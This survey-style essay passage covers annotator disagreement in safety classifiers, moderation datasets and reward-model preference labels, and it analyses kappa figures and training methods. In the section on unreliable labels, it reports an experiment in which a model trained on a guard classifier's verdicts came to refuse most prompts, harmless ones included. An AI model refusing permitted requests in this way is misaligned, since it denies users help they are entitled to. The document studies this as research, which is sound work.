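They left how to achieve such quality consistently to a later post, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026), from a different Google team, address the related problem of how to divide a budget between more items and more raters per item. They focus on whether benchmark results can be reproduced, not on how to train experts to agree.

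### The same annotators on random and near-boundary posts

Without a crowd or expert kappa for random ads, Google's figures can't show how much harder the selected ones were. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a study of the social network Bluesky, comes closer. The same two people labelled four sets of 1,000 posts: random posts, posts that Bluesky had flagged, unflagged posts that closely resembled flagged ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities. The third set is similar to one side of Google's pairs.

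The kappas in the table are estimates that assume both annotators used "unsafe" as often as the final labels did. (The same calculation for all 4,000 posts gives 0.81, which matches the published figure.)

| Posts | Finally judged unsafe | Disagreements per 1,000 | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 31 | 0.41 |
| Unflagged, but similar to flagged posts | 34.6% | 120 | 0.73 |
| Flagged by Bluesky | 83.7% | 163 | 0.40 |
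| Verified organisations | 0% | 0 | undefined |

The two people disagreed almost four times as often on the lookalike posts as on random ones, yet kappa was much higher on the lookalikes. So if Google published a kappa below 0.81 for random ads, that alone would not mean experts found them harder.

The annotators were two of the researchers, not professional moderators. They labelled the random posts first and refined their rules while settling those disagreements, so they had clearer rules for the lookalikes. If anything, that should have narrowed the difference between the two sets.

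Majumdar and colleagues also looked at flagged posts that two models labelled differently under the same written policy, which are the kind of posts query by committee would pick. Two of the researchers judged which model's label was better, or whether both or neither were right, and their kappa was only 0.27. That figure isn't comparable with the others because the researchers were comparing two decisions, not labelling posts. The difficulty varied with the type of disagreement. When one model called a post sexual and the other called it pornographic, the judges preferred "sexual" 89% of the time. When the choice was between rude and safe, they agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases. The models therefore disagreed on some posts that had a clear answer and on others where people disagreed too.

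### Offensive pairings of searches and ads

A second Google system deals with ads that are offensive only when shown for a particular search. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for a graduation dress for an eight-year-old.

Kumar and colleagues looked for borderline pairings partly because offensive pairings are so rare in a random sample that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent. They give no error rate for this, but it fits the baggage-search experiments, in which people missed more weapons when weapons were rare. If Google's crowdworkers had the same trouble with a stream of ads that was 95% benign, some of the advantage of the expert labels came from a better mix of ads rather than from expertise.

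Kumar and colleagues start with ads that people have labelled offensive. They link ads with similar images and landing pages, then spread the "offensive" label along the links. They use the ads that score above a threshold to sample borderline pairings. Several thousand human labels on these pairings helped train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one. In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairings shown by more than 80% at the same rate of false alarms. But the new system also had a different architecture and a far larger training set, so the effect of the borderline examples is again unknown.

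The same paper attributes much of the label noise that held back an earlier model to disagreement over borderline cases. Oversampling the rare positives helped little and often amplified the noise, and deeper networks became more confident in their mistakes. To clean the labels, the team took majority votes and kept labels only from raters who did well on a set of unambiguous examples. That test has the same weakness as the check questions in the GPT-4 experiment, because it leaves out the debatable cases. In a third step, which seems better aimed, specialists rechecked labels that conflicted with a preliminary model's confident predictions, much as Ipeirotis and colleagues had done in simulation.

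Kumar and colleagues also compared subject experts with an automated rater, a large model that writes out its reasoning, on a set of difficult borderline examples. When the two disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often than with the individual experts. The paper gives no counts, and if the panel read the model's reasoning before deciding, that may have biased it toward the model. Still, the result is a reason not to treat one expert's label on a borderline ad as the right answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses policy experts' labels as ground truth to check a language model, but also finds that the majority of three human reviews differs measurably from a single review.

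Seniority is not a safe guide to the right answer either. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, 51 days more experience than that colleague. They interpret this as experts correcting novices, but they count the last decision in each case as correct, so the result would be the same if senior moderators just had the final say.

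## Safety classifiers for chatbots: where and why labellers disagree

Requests that break a chatbot's rules can be even rarer than clickbait among Google's ads. Markov, Zhang and colleagues describe how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation service in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, or about four and two prompts in every 10,000.

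### How OpenAI chose texts for labelling

In each round, OpenAI's latest classifier scored a large random sample of production traffic, and three rules selected texts from it in parallel. The first picked texts at random, to keep part of the training data representative. The second picked texts that scored above a threshold for some category, to find likely violations. The third was uncertainty sampling.

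OpenAI compared this mixture with random sampling alone. Both runs started from 6,000 labelled public examples and added about 2,000 newly labelled texts in each of three rounds. About 40% of the texts chosen by the mixture broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the mixture's texts and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 40 texts compared with two in 6,000. The classifier also improved more with the mixture than with random sampling in every category.

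Annotators labelled the selected texts during the experiment, so the comparison includes the effect of their mistakes. But the experiment tested the three rules together, so it doesn't show what the uncertain texts contributed. The high-score rule probably found many of the violations. OpenAI was well placed to compare label reliability on random, high-scoring and uncertain texts, but Markov and colleagues give no agreement figures for any of them.

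OpenAI reports that vague instructions forced annotators to rely on their own judgement, and that the resulting inconsistent labels interfered with the model's training. It therefore held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and on cases where annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with more examples and clearer definitions. Finer categories also helped. For instance, the hate category has a permitted level for quoting a hateful remark in order to comment on it, so annotators don't each have to decide whether a quotation counts. It is unknown how much agreement improved.

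Because violations are so rare, the auditors checked ten texts in each category that annotators had marked as violations and ten that the classifier scored above 50%, rather than relying on overall accuracy. These checks miss violations that neither the annotators nor the classifier flagged. To find other mistakes, OpenAI split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to check the other half's labels. If more than 30% of an audited sample of the texts where label and model disagreed were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all such texts.

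### Agreement on prompts, responses and refusals

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports separate agreement figures for whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Three annotators made all three judgements on each of the 1,725 prompt–response pairs in the test set of its dataset, WildGuardMix.

Other projects cover some of the same judgements. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people checked each of a language model's safety labels against a written rule. *DisaBench* (2026) deals with harms to disabled people. *BeaverTails* (2023) contains crowdworkers' labels for question-answer pairs. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the researchers labelled refusals on XSTest, a set of unsafe requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

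| Source | Measure | Harmful prompt | Harmful response | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| *DisaBench* | alpha (prompts), mean Cohen's kappa (responses) | 0.63 | 0.31 | – |
| *BabelSafe* | individual match with the dataset's label | 83–88% | 73% | – |
| *BeaverTails* | agreement between crowdworkers | – | 82% | – |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | agreement between two annotators | – | – | 90–95% |

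The figures within a column can't be compared because their measures differ too much. (With 55% of answers labelled unsafe, for example, 82% agreement would be a kappa of about 0.63.) Within each row, responses are harder to judge than prompts wherever both figures exist, and refusals seem to be easiest. A refusal is usually visible in the wording, whereas judging harm means estimating how useful a partial or evasive answer would be to someone with bad intentions. Some responses refuse and then comply anyway, and *CourtGuard* (2026) lists these among the main reasons labels changed when a single safe-or-unsafe verdict replaced WildGuard's three judgements.

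### Prompts near a classifier's boundary

Most of these figures describe whole datasets, not the examples that active learning would select. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) studied prompts closer to these. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training data. From the rest, they kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students labelled these prompts on a four-point scale (completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful, completely harmful). The researchers then reduced the labels to safe or harmful.

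On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa was 0.55, the same as for prompts in Rao and colleagues' test set. This is only weak evidence that the selected prompts were no harder, because the annotators and instructions were different. Students could also flag prompts for removal if they were too ambiguous, which removed some of the hardest cases.

Ferrao and colleagues write that most disagreements were between neighbouring points on the scale, not across the line between safe and harmful. But a disagreement can be both, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours on opposite sides of that line. If the two classes were about equally common, a kappa of 0.55 means that two students disagreed on safe versus harmful about 22% of the time.

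The students also disagreed with the dataset's existing labels on 27.5% of prompts. In an earlier audit of 500 items, GPT-4's labels for prompts had differed from the human majority on only 8%. So the selected prompts were probably harder or worse labelled, although single students would differ from any reference labels more often than a majority would. If every prompt has one right answer and all errors are independent, the 22% and 27.5% rates imply that the students were wrong on about 13% of prompts and the original labels on about 20%.

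The corrected labels helped slightly. When the researchers changed only the labels and kept the prompts and training method the same, average F1 rose from 0.800 to 0.811. Google's ad experiment lacked this kind of control. The students had also written a sentence on what each user was trying to achieve. Adding these descriptions raised F1 to 0.822, about the same gain as the corrected labels gave.

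The labels are harder to interpret because each student received prompts from a different slice of the probability range, such as 0.35 to 0.40. A strict student would make their slice look more harmful than the neighbouring ones, and a classifier could learn that difference as if it were a property of the prompts.

### 104 opinions on each conversation

With only two or three labels per example, it is hard to tell a minority view from a mistake. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups. Each person judged the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke the chatbot into saying something unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 annotators for poor work, such as suspiciously fast answers, about 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe"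 and 6% "unsure".

The scoring rule may explain some of the disagreement. Annotators answered 16 questions about each reply, and a single "yes" made the overall rating unsafe. Someone who mistakenly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would therefore rate about 15% of safe replies as unsafe.

The ranking of ethnic groups by internal agreement depended on the measure. By a standard reliability coefficient, Latine annotators agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. By two measures of how concentrated the votes were, white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least.

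Google's safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the experts called the reply unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did. This imbalance suggests that the experts applied a stricter standard. Majority voting also contributes to the imbalance, since a reply that 45% of annotators consider unsafe counts as safe.

### Three sources of disagreement

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of disagreement about safety: operational failures, where annotators misunderstand the task or do it badly; policy ambiguity, where the rule can be read in more than one way; and value pluralism, where people hold different views about what is harmful. They try to identify these sources from existing labels, without asking annotators for explanations, because people often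 can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

Their method describes each text by the concepts it contains, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject, without judging whether they are harmful. The researchers then fit a simple model to each annotator's labels. One version is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts. It predicts "unsafe" if any rule applies and "safe" otherwise. Comparing two annotators' lists shows which combinations only one of them treats as unsafe.

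Applied to the human labels in DICES, the method produced these examples:

| Source | What some annotators did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure | marked a safe reply as unsafe because the user's message was harmful | explain the task again and retrain them |
| Policy ambiguity | marked a reply as unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing | state in the rule whether changing the subject is enough |
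| Value pluralism | millennials, unlike older annotators, mostly rejected a friendly change of subject after a user claimed that the Earth is flat | record how opinions are distributed and decide how to use them |

The remedies differ because the same split of votes can mean different things. Suppose that 30 of 100 annotators call a reply unsafe. If those 30 were judging the user's message by mistake, their votes are errors, and a model trained to reproduce the 30% would learn to penalise good replies. If the rule is unclear, the split reflects how people guess at its meaning, and whoever owns the rule should clarify it. If the 30 understood the rule and object to the reply, their votes are useful information that a majority vote would discard, and retraining them would only teach them to hide their view.

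The method can't tell these situations apart by itself. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that it shows what annotators disagree about but not why, and that ambiguity and pluralism often overlap. In the table, a chatbot that changes the subject is an example of both. Researchers could try to separate them by adding a sentence to the rule about changing the subject and having the same people label the replies again. If the age groups then agreed, an unclear rule would explain most of the difference, although some annotators might follow the new sentence while still disagreeing with it.

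### Findings about people and findings about language models

Most of the paper's measurements concern language models acting as annotators. On BeaverTails answers about drugs and weapons, pairs drawn from five models gave conflicting labels 10% to 20% of the time. The simple models reproduced 71% to 83% of the language models' labels on these answers, and 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix. But on WildGuardMix the rule lists caught only 48% to 62% of the items the language models had labelled unsafe. In a controlled test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference.

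Oesterling and colleagues suggest that human annotators would probably disagree more than the language models did. The crowdworkers in *BeaverTails* agreed 82% of the time, so they disagreed about 18% of the time. That is within the models' range, although the figure covers every type of harm.

The findings about labellers are mainly illustrative, because they come from 350 conversations and the comparisons between groups use each group's majority label. If 52% of one group and 48% of another call a reply unsafe, the groups count as disagreeing even though their opinions are nearly the same. By this measure, most groups had rules that picked out replies that the group's majority considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

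Disagreement between models can still help find contested texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 language models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people. But models can also differ because their developers defined harm differently. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety judges had pairwise kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66, and each was more sensitive to particular kinds of harm.

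### A separate class for controversial content

Another response to borderline content is to stop forcing it into "safe" or "unsafe". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety classifiers with a third class, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on an application's policy. The developers, the Qwen Team, had few such examples in their human-labelled and synthetic data, so they created the labels from conflicts between models:

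1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half they trained a strict classifier and a lenient one, by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. Both classifiers labelled the other half, and any text on which they conflicted became "controversial".
4. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model to reduce errors in the labels.

"Controversial" therefore means that a text falls between a strict and a lenient version of the model's boundary. The label marks a band of borderline cases, much like Ferrao and colleagues' range of 0.35 to 0.65, and isn't based on a count of human votes. Given the 13-model study, people probably disagree about many of these texts too, but others may just be texts that the classifiers haven't learned to classify.

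The team tested a version with 4 billion parameters on seven sets of prompts, counting controversial prompts first as unsafe and then as safe. The table gives F1 scores for five of the sets and the average for all seven.

| Test set | Two classes only | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
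| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average of seven | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |

The third class does not improve the average score when the same setting is used for every test set. Choosing the better setting for each test set raises the average to 89.4, but that choice relies on the test scores. An operator could choose fairly by first labelling a small sample of its own traffic. In practice, the third class lets one classifier serve applications with different policies without retraining.

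That may not require a third class. *FlexGuard* (2026) gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and the operator blocks everything above 20, 40 or 60, depending on how strict the application should be. An ordinary two-class model also gives a probability, so moving its threshold might have produced some of the same improvement.

The class also doesn't show why a text is borderline. An unclear rule, a conflict of values and a gap in the model's knowledge all produce the same label, though they need different remedies.

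The choice of setting changed F1 by less than seven points on responses, compared with more than 15 on Aegis prompts. So datasets seem to differ more in their policies on prompts, even though annotators within a dataset agree less about responses. The Qwen Team suggests that some datasets' policies allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the chatbot will answer them safely, while others are meant to stop any risk at the prompt.

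### What unreliable labels do to a filter

Labelling errors make a filter too strict or too permissive overall only if they lean in one direction. The students in Ferrao and colleagues' study changed the labels of 15.2% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. A filter that reproduced the old labels would block nearly the right number of these prompts, but often the wrong ones, and moving its threshold would not fix that. In DICES, by contrast, the share of replies labelled unsafe was 26 percentage points higher for the experts than for the crowd's majority. A filter trained on the majority labels would be much more permissive than the experts, and lowering its threshold could correct part of the difference.

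As with abusive comments, how to treat disputed content depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *DisaBench*, two annotators disagreed about 143 responses, and a third annotator judged 57 of them harmful and 86 safe. If the third annotator was right, blocking all 143 is worthwhile only if letting through a harmful response is at least one and a half times as bad as blocking a safe one.

Training a chatbot on a safety filter's verdicts can lead to more needless refusals. In one experiment, the Qwen Team rewarded a small model only if Qwen3Guard called its output "safe", so "controversial" counted as a failure. On a test with 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that rate covers the whole test, the model must have refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts. The main cause was probably that the reward did not penalise refusals. With a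 reward that also penalised refusals and scored helpfulness, the rate was 5.3%. The WildGuard classifier rated 98.1% of this second model's responses safe, but a larger Qwen model rated 86.5% safe.

Disagreement also limits how well a test set can rank filters. Annotators could answer "unsure", and Rao and colleagues removed items on which all three gave different answers. They kept items with a two-to-one split and treated the majority as correct. If about half the prompts are harmful, a kappa of 0.55 implies a two-to-one split on roughly a third of prompts. About 5% of the majority labels would then be wrong if annotators were equally reliable on every prompt, and more would be wrong if errors concentrate on hard prompts. WildGuard, a competitor called PolyGuard and the largest Qwen3Guard model all have F1 scores between 88 and 89 on these prompts, which is too close to show which is best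 given the likely label error.

Rao and colleagues also rechecked items where GPT-4's label differed from the majority label. The recheck should have corrected some mistakes, but not those that GPT-4 and the annotators both made, so it may have favoured GPT-4 when they later tested it alongside other systems.

Discarding disputed items can also make chatbots look safer than they are. In *DisaBench*, the harmful share was 17.5% among responses on which both annotators agreed, and 23.6% once disputed responses were included. *BabelSafe* keeps responses on which its ten annotators split five to five, and counts them as failures to confirm the dataset's label.

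*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combines 32,460 examples from nine datasets and relabels them under a single set of categories, using several language models and human adjudicators. This should remove conflicts between the datasets' policies. A test could report a filter's scores separately for items that still divide annotators and items on which they are unanimous. A developer could then see whether a new version catches more clear violations or only matches the labels of a different half of the annotators.

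## Preference comparisons for reward models: agreement on close pairs

A reward model learns from preference pairs, whereas a safety classifier judges one text at a time. When the two responses in a pair are about equally good, even careful annotators will often choose differently, and the usual model of preferences predicts how often this happens.

### From reward differences to expected agreement

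Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard method. The reward model gives each response a score, $r$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$ to the loss, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

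Suppose two annotators judge a pair independently and each prefers A with probability $p$. They agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Reward difference | Chance of preferring the better response | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

For a small difference $d$, agreement exceeds 50% by only about $d^2/8$, so it stays near chance across a range of close pairs. This calculation assumes that no annotator is careless or tired, so low agreement on close pairs is not evidence of bad annotators.

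Disagreement between annotators also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, each annotator picks the more popular response 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual labels. If 46% of the pairs are obvious and annotators choose at random on the rest, agreement is still 73%, but a perfect model would match only 73% of labels.

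In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked the logistic curve against choices by crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic. They grouped held-out comparisons by the difference between the two responses' scores. Accuracy followed the curve closely for a model trained only on helpfulness, but a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. So the curve holds on average, but a group average can't show whether it holds for each pair.

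### Agreement in the early datasets

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), labellers comparing two summaries agreed with one another 72% of the time. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), where labellers compared chatbot-style responses, agreement was 72.6% among those who produced the training data and 77.3% in a separate group. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, even though the dataset left out pairs with the weakest preferences. The researchers suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons used to measure this were unusually hard.

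These overall rates combine easy and hard pairs. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same reinforcement-trained model, and about 80% when a person wrote one and a weaker model wrote the other. If all pairs within each group were equally hard, these rates would correspond to reward differences of 1.2 and 2.1. After discussing comparisons, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can correct oversights, but the judgments are then no longer independent.

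Taking the most common of three labels raised the labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If all pairs were equally hard and the labellers' errors were independent, the expected figure would be 78%. If labellers had disagreed only on pairs where they chose at random, a majority vote would not have raised agreement. Many of the disputed pairs therefore seem to have had a response that most people would prefer.

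Labels can also depend on one another. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. A labeller who wrongly ranks the best of nine responses last gets eight pairs wrong. The reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, so they trained on all the pairs from each prompt together.

For *Llama 2* (2023), a report on Meta's chat models, Touvron and colleagues asked annotators how strongly they preferred the response they chose. The table shows how often each of Meta's two reward models picked the same response as the annotator, each on its own kind of test data.

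| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

These are model accuracies, so the bottom row may reflect near-random labels, distinctions the models hadn't learned, or both. Touvron and colleagues add that human agreement was also higher on more distinct pairs, but give no figures. As Meta's chat models improved, a growing share of pairs fell into the bottom row because both responses were now good. Annotators faced closer comparisons over time, even though no rule selected close pairs.

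### Newer figures and the effect of filtering

Later datasets collected several labels per pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual labels behind two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each labelled by four annotators. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the differences between HelpSteer2 ratings.

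In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to compare HelpSteer2's responses directly, on a six-point scale from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. They then filtered the labels in two steps.

| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All | 0.489 |
| The three most similar labels per pair, without pairs on which these differ by more than two points | 0.843 |
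| The same, without pairs whose average rounds to zero | 0.878 |

Most of this increase would occur even if the labels were poor. If five annotators chose by coin flip, at least three would match, so keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement. The filter can also discard the labels of a large minority. If five annotators answer −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2, the three most similar labels are all 2, and the pair counts as unanimous although two people thought the other response was much better.

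Wang and colleagues removed pairs with near-zero averages, 22% of the samples, because they might add noise to training. Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering generally hurt. Low-confidence labels improved their reward model, though less than confident ones did.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has 40,476 samples and reports a weighted kappa above 0.8 in every subset. It compares this with HelpSteer2's 0.878, which was calculated after filtering, so the two numbers probably don't measure raw agreement.

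Irrelevant influences are also most likely to decide the label on close pairs. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap. The reading order may have caused this, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. However, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so there is often a real difference between equally rated responses.

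A clearer question can also raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. With a single question, two people who see the same strengths in each response can still choose differently because one cares more about safety.

### Strong preferences in opposite directions

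Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless no one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, allowing several per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
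|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model can do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

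Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes, but the evidence in their table is weaker than it looks. The categories describe how the responses differ, and none covers an annotator who clicked the wrong button or skimmed the text. A careless choice between a long answer and a short one would count as a disagreement about length. Most pairs differ in length or format, so it would help to know how often the same differences appear in pairs on which everyone agreed.

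In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first response significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better. These strong disagreements make up roughly 28% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 63% in HelpSteer2, and they aren't near-ties. Some may still be mistakes. If annotators mistakenly gave a strong vote to the wrong response 3% of the time, about 11% of pairs with four annotators would contain such a vote. Four labels are too few to tell whether a lone dissenter made a mistake or represents a real minority.

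An average score can't distinguish a near-tie from a split between two groups with opposite preferences. Suppose everyone is indifferent between the responses to one prompt, while for another prompt, half the population has a reward difference of 3 in favour of A and the other half has a difference of 3 in favour of B. The average difference is zero for both prompts.

| | Everyone indifferent | Two equal camps |
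|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 50% | 50% |
| Two random annotators agree | 50% | 50% |
| An annotator who has forgotten the pair repeats the same choice | 50% | 91% |
| Average reward difference | 0 | 0 |

When labelers split evenly on a close pair, each person may be nearly indifferent, or people may hold firm but opposing preferences. Collecting a single A-or-B choice from more people cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers can tell them apart by asking the same people again or by asking how strongly they prefer their choice.

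Standard reward models failed to distinguish the pairs on which annotators were divided from the rest. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. The table shows the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every label |
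|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strong preferences both ways | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, both models were most confident about the pairs that people disagreed on most strongly. Training on every label lowered confidence throughout but didn't separate the pairs people disagreed on from those they agreed on. One possible reason is that people feel strongly about obvious differences, such as between a refusal and a full answer, and the model has learned which response people usually prefer. On both datasets, using a small reward margin to find pairs with strong disagreement worked slightly worse than guessing.

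### Training on uncertain labels

Several training methods are designed to use the information that a majority label discards, and each makes a different assumption about why people disagree. The table shows what each method would learn from two pairs with four labels each. The first pair has two slight preferences each way, and the second has two strong preferences each way.

| Method | Slight preferences both ways | Strong preferences both ways | Assumption about disagreement |
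|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, as in HelpSteer2-Preference | pair dropped | pair dropped | it is noise |
| Margin term | difference of 0 | difference of 0 | stated strength measures a gap in quality that everyone shares |
| Soft label | difference of 0 | difference of 0 | people share one scale and choose with the same amount of randomness |
| Predicted variance | difference of 0, low variance | difference of 0, high variance | people's rewards for a response follow a bell curve |

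A margin term changes the loss to $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$, where $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. With $m = 3$, a pair whose chosen response already scores 3 higher has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores and no margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The gains have been small. In Llama 2, margins of up to 1 raised average accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0%. Margins of up to 3 gave 62.9% and slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) used GPT-4 to grade the strength of each preference, which raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 60.8% to 61.7%.

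Wang and colleagues found no overall gain from adding a margin when they trained from scratch (91.5% on the RewardBench benchmark with and without it). They got 92.7% by multiplying the ordinary loss by $m$, so that a "much better" pair counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared loss functions and favoured plain Bradley–Terry over margin-based alternatives. *Beyond the Binary* instead uses synthetic judgements to estimate how much users would disagree, and adds the estimate to the loss as a margin term. The method is meant for prompts with several correct answers and for responses that paraphrase each other, where reward models correlate only weakly with users' preferences.

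Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, added a margin and a prompt-dependent noise level to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their loss replaces the reward difference $d$ with $(d - m)/q$, where $m$ is the margin and $q$ is the predicted noise for the prompt. This assumes that uncertainty comes from the prompt, for example from a vague request. Their best version beat ordinary DPO on 68.0% of 400 test prompts and 65.3% of 800, as judged by a Skywork reward model. That version also corrected for response length, so the gain can't be attributed to the noise estimate alone. They also warn that $q$ may reflect the model's own errors instead of annotators' uncertainty.

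A soft label is the share of annotators who chose A. If three out of four did, the loss is lowest at a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, whereas training on the majority label keeps increasing the difference. Training on every individual label has the same effect as training on the soft label. With only three or four annotators per pair, the share is a rough estimate of how likely an annotator is to choose A.

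Letting annotators declare a tie provides information that a forced choice loses. The Rao–Kupper model, which Khorasani and colleagues mention, extends Bradley–Terry with a threshold $t$. A person chooses A with probability $\sigma(d - t)$, chooses B with probability $\sigma(-d - t)$, and otherwise declares a tie. With $t = 0.5$, indifferent people would declare a tie 24% of the time, but people in the two opposed camps would do so only 5% of the time. The model assumes that annotators declare a tie because the responses seem equally good, not because they want to finish quickly. Wang and colleagues had a similar concern and left out the tie option so that annotators couldn't avoid choosing.

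### Models that predict variance

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. A difference in reward of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and 1.5 or more as a strong preference. If the mean difference is 0, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences when the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, but 20% ties and 45% strong preferences when it is 2.

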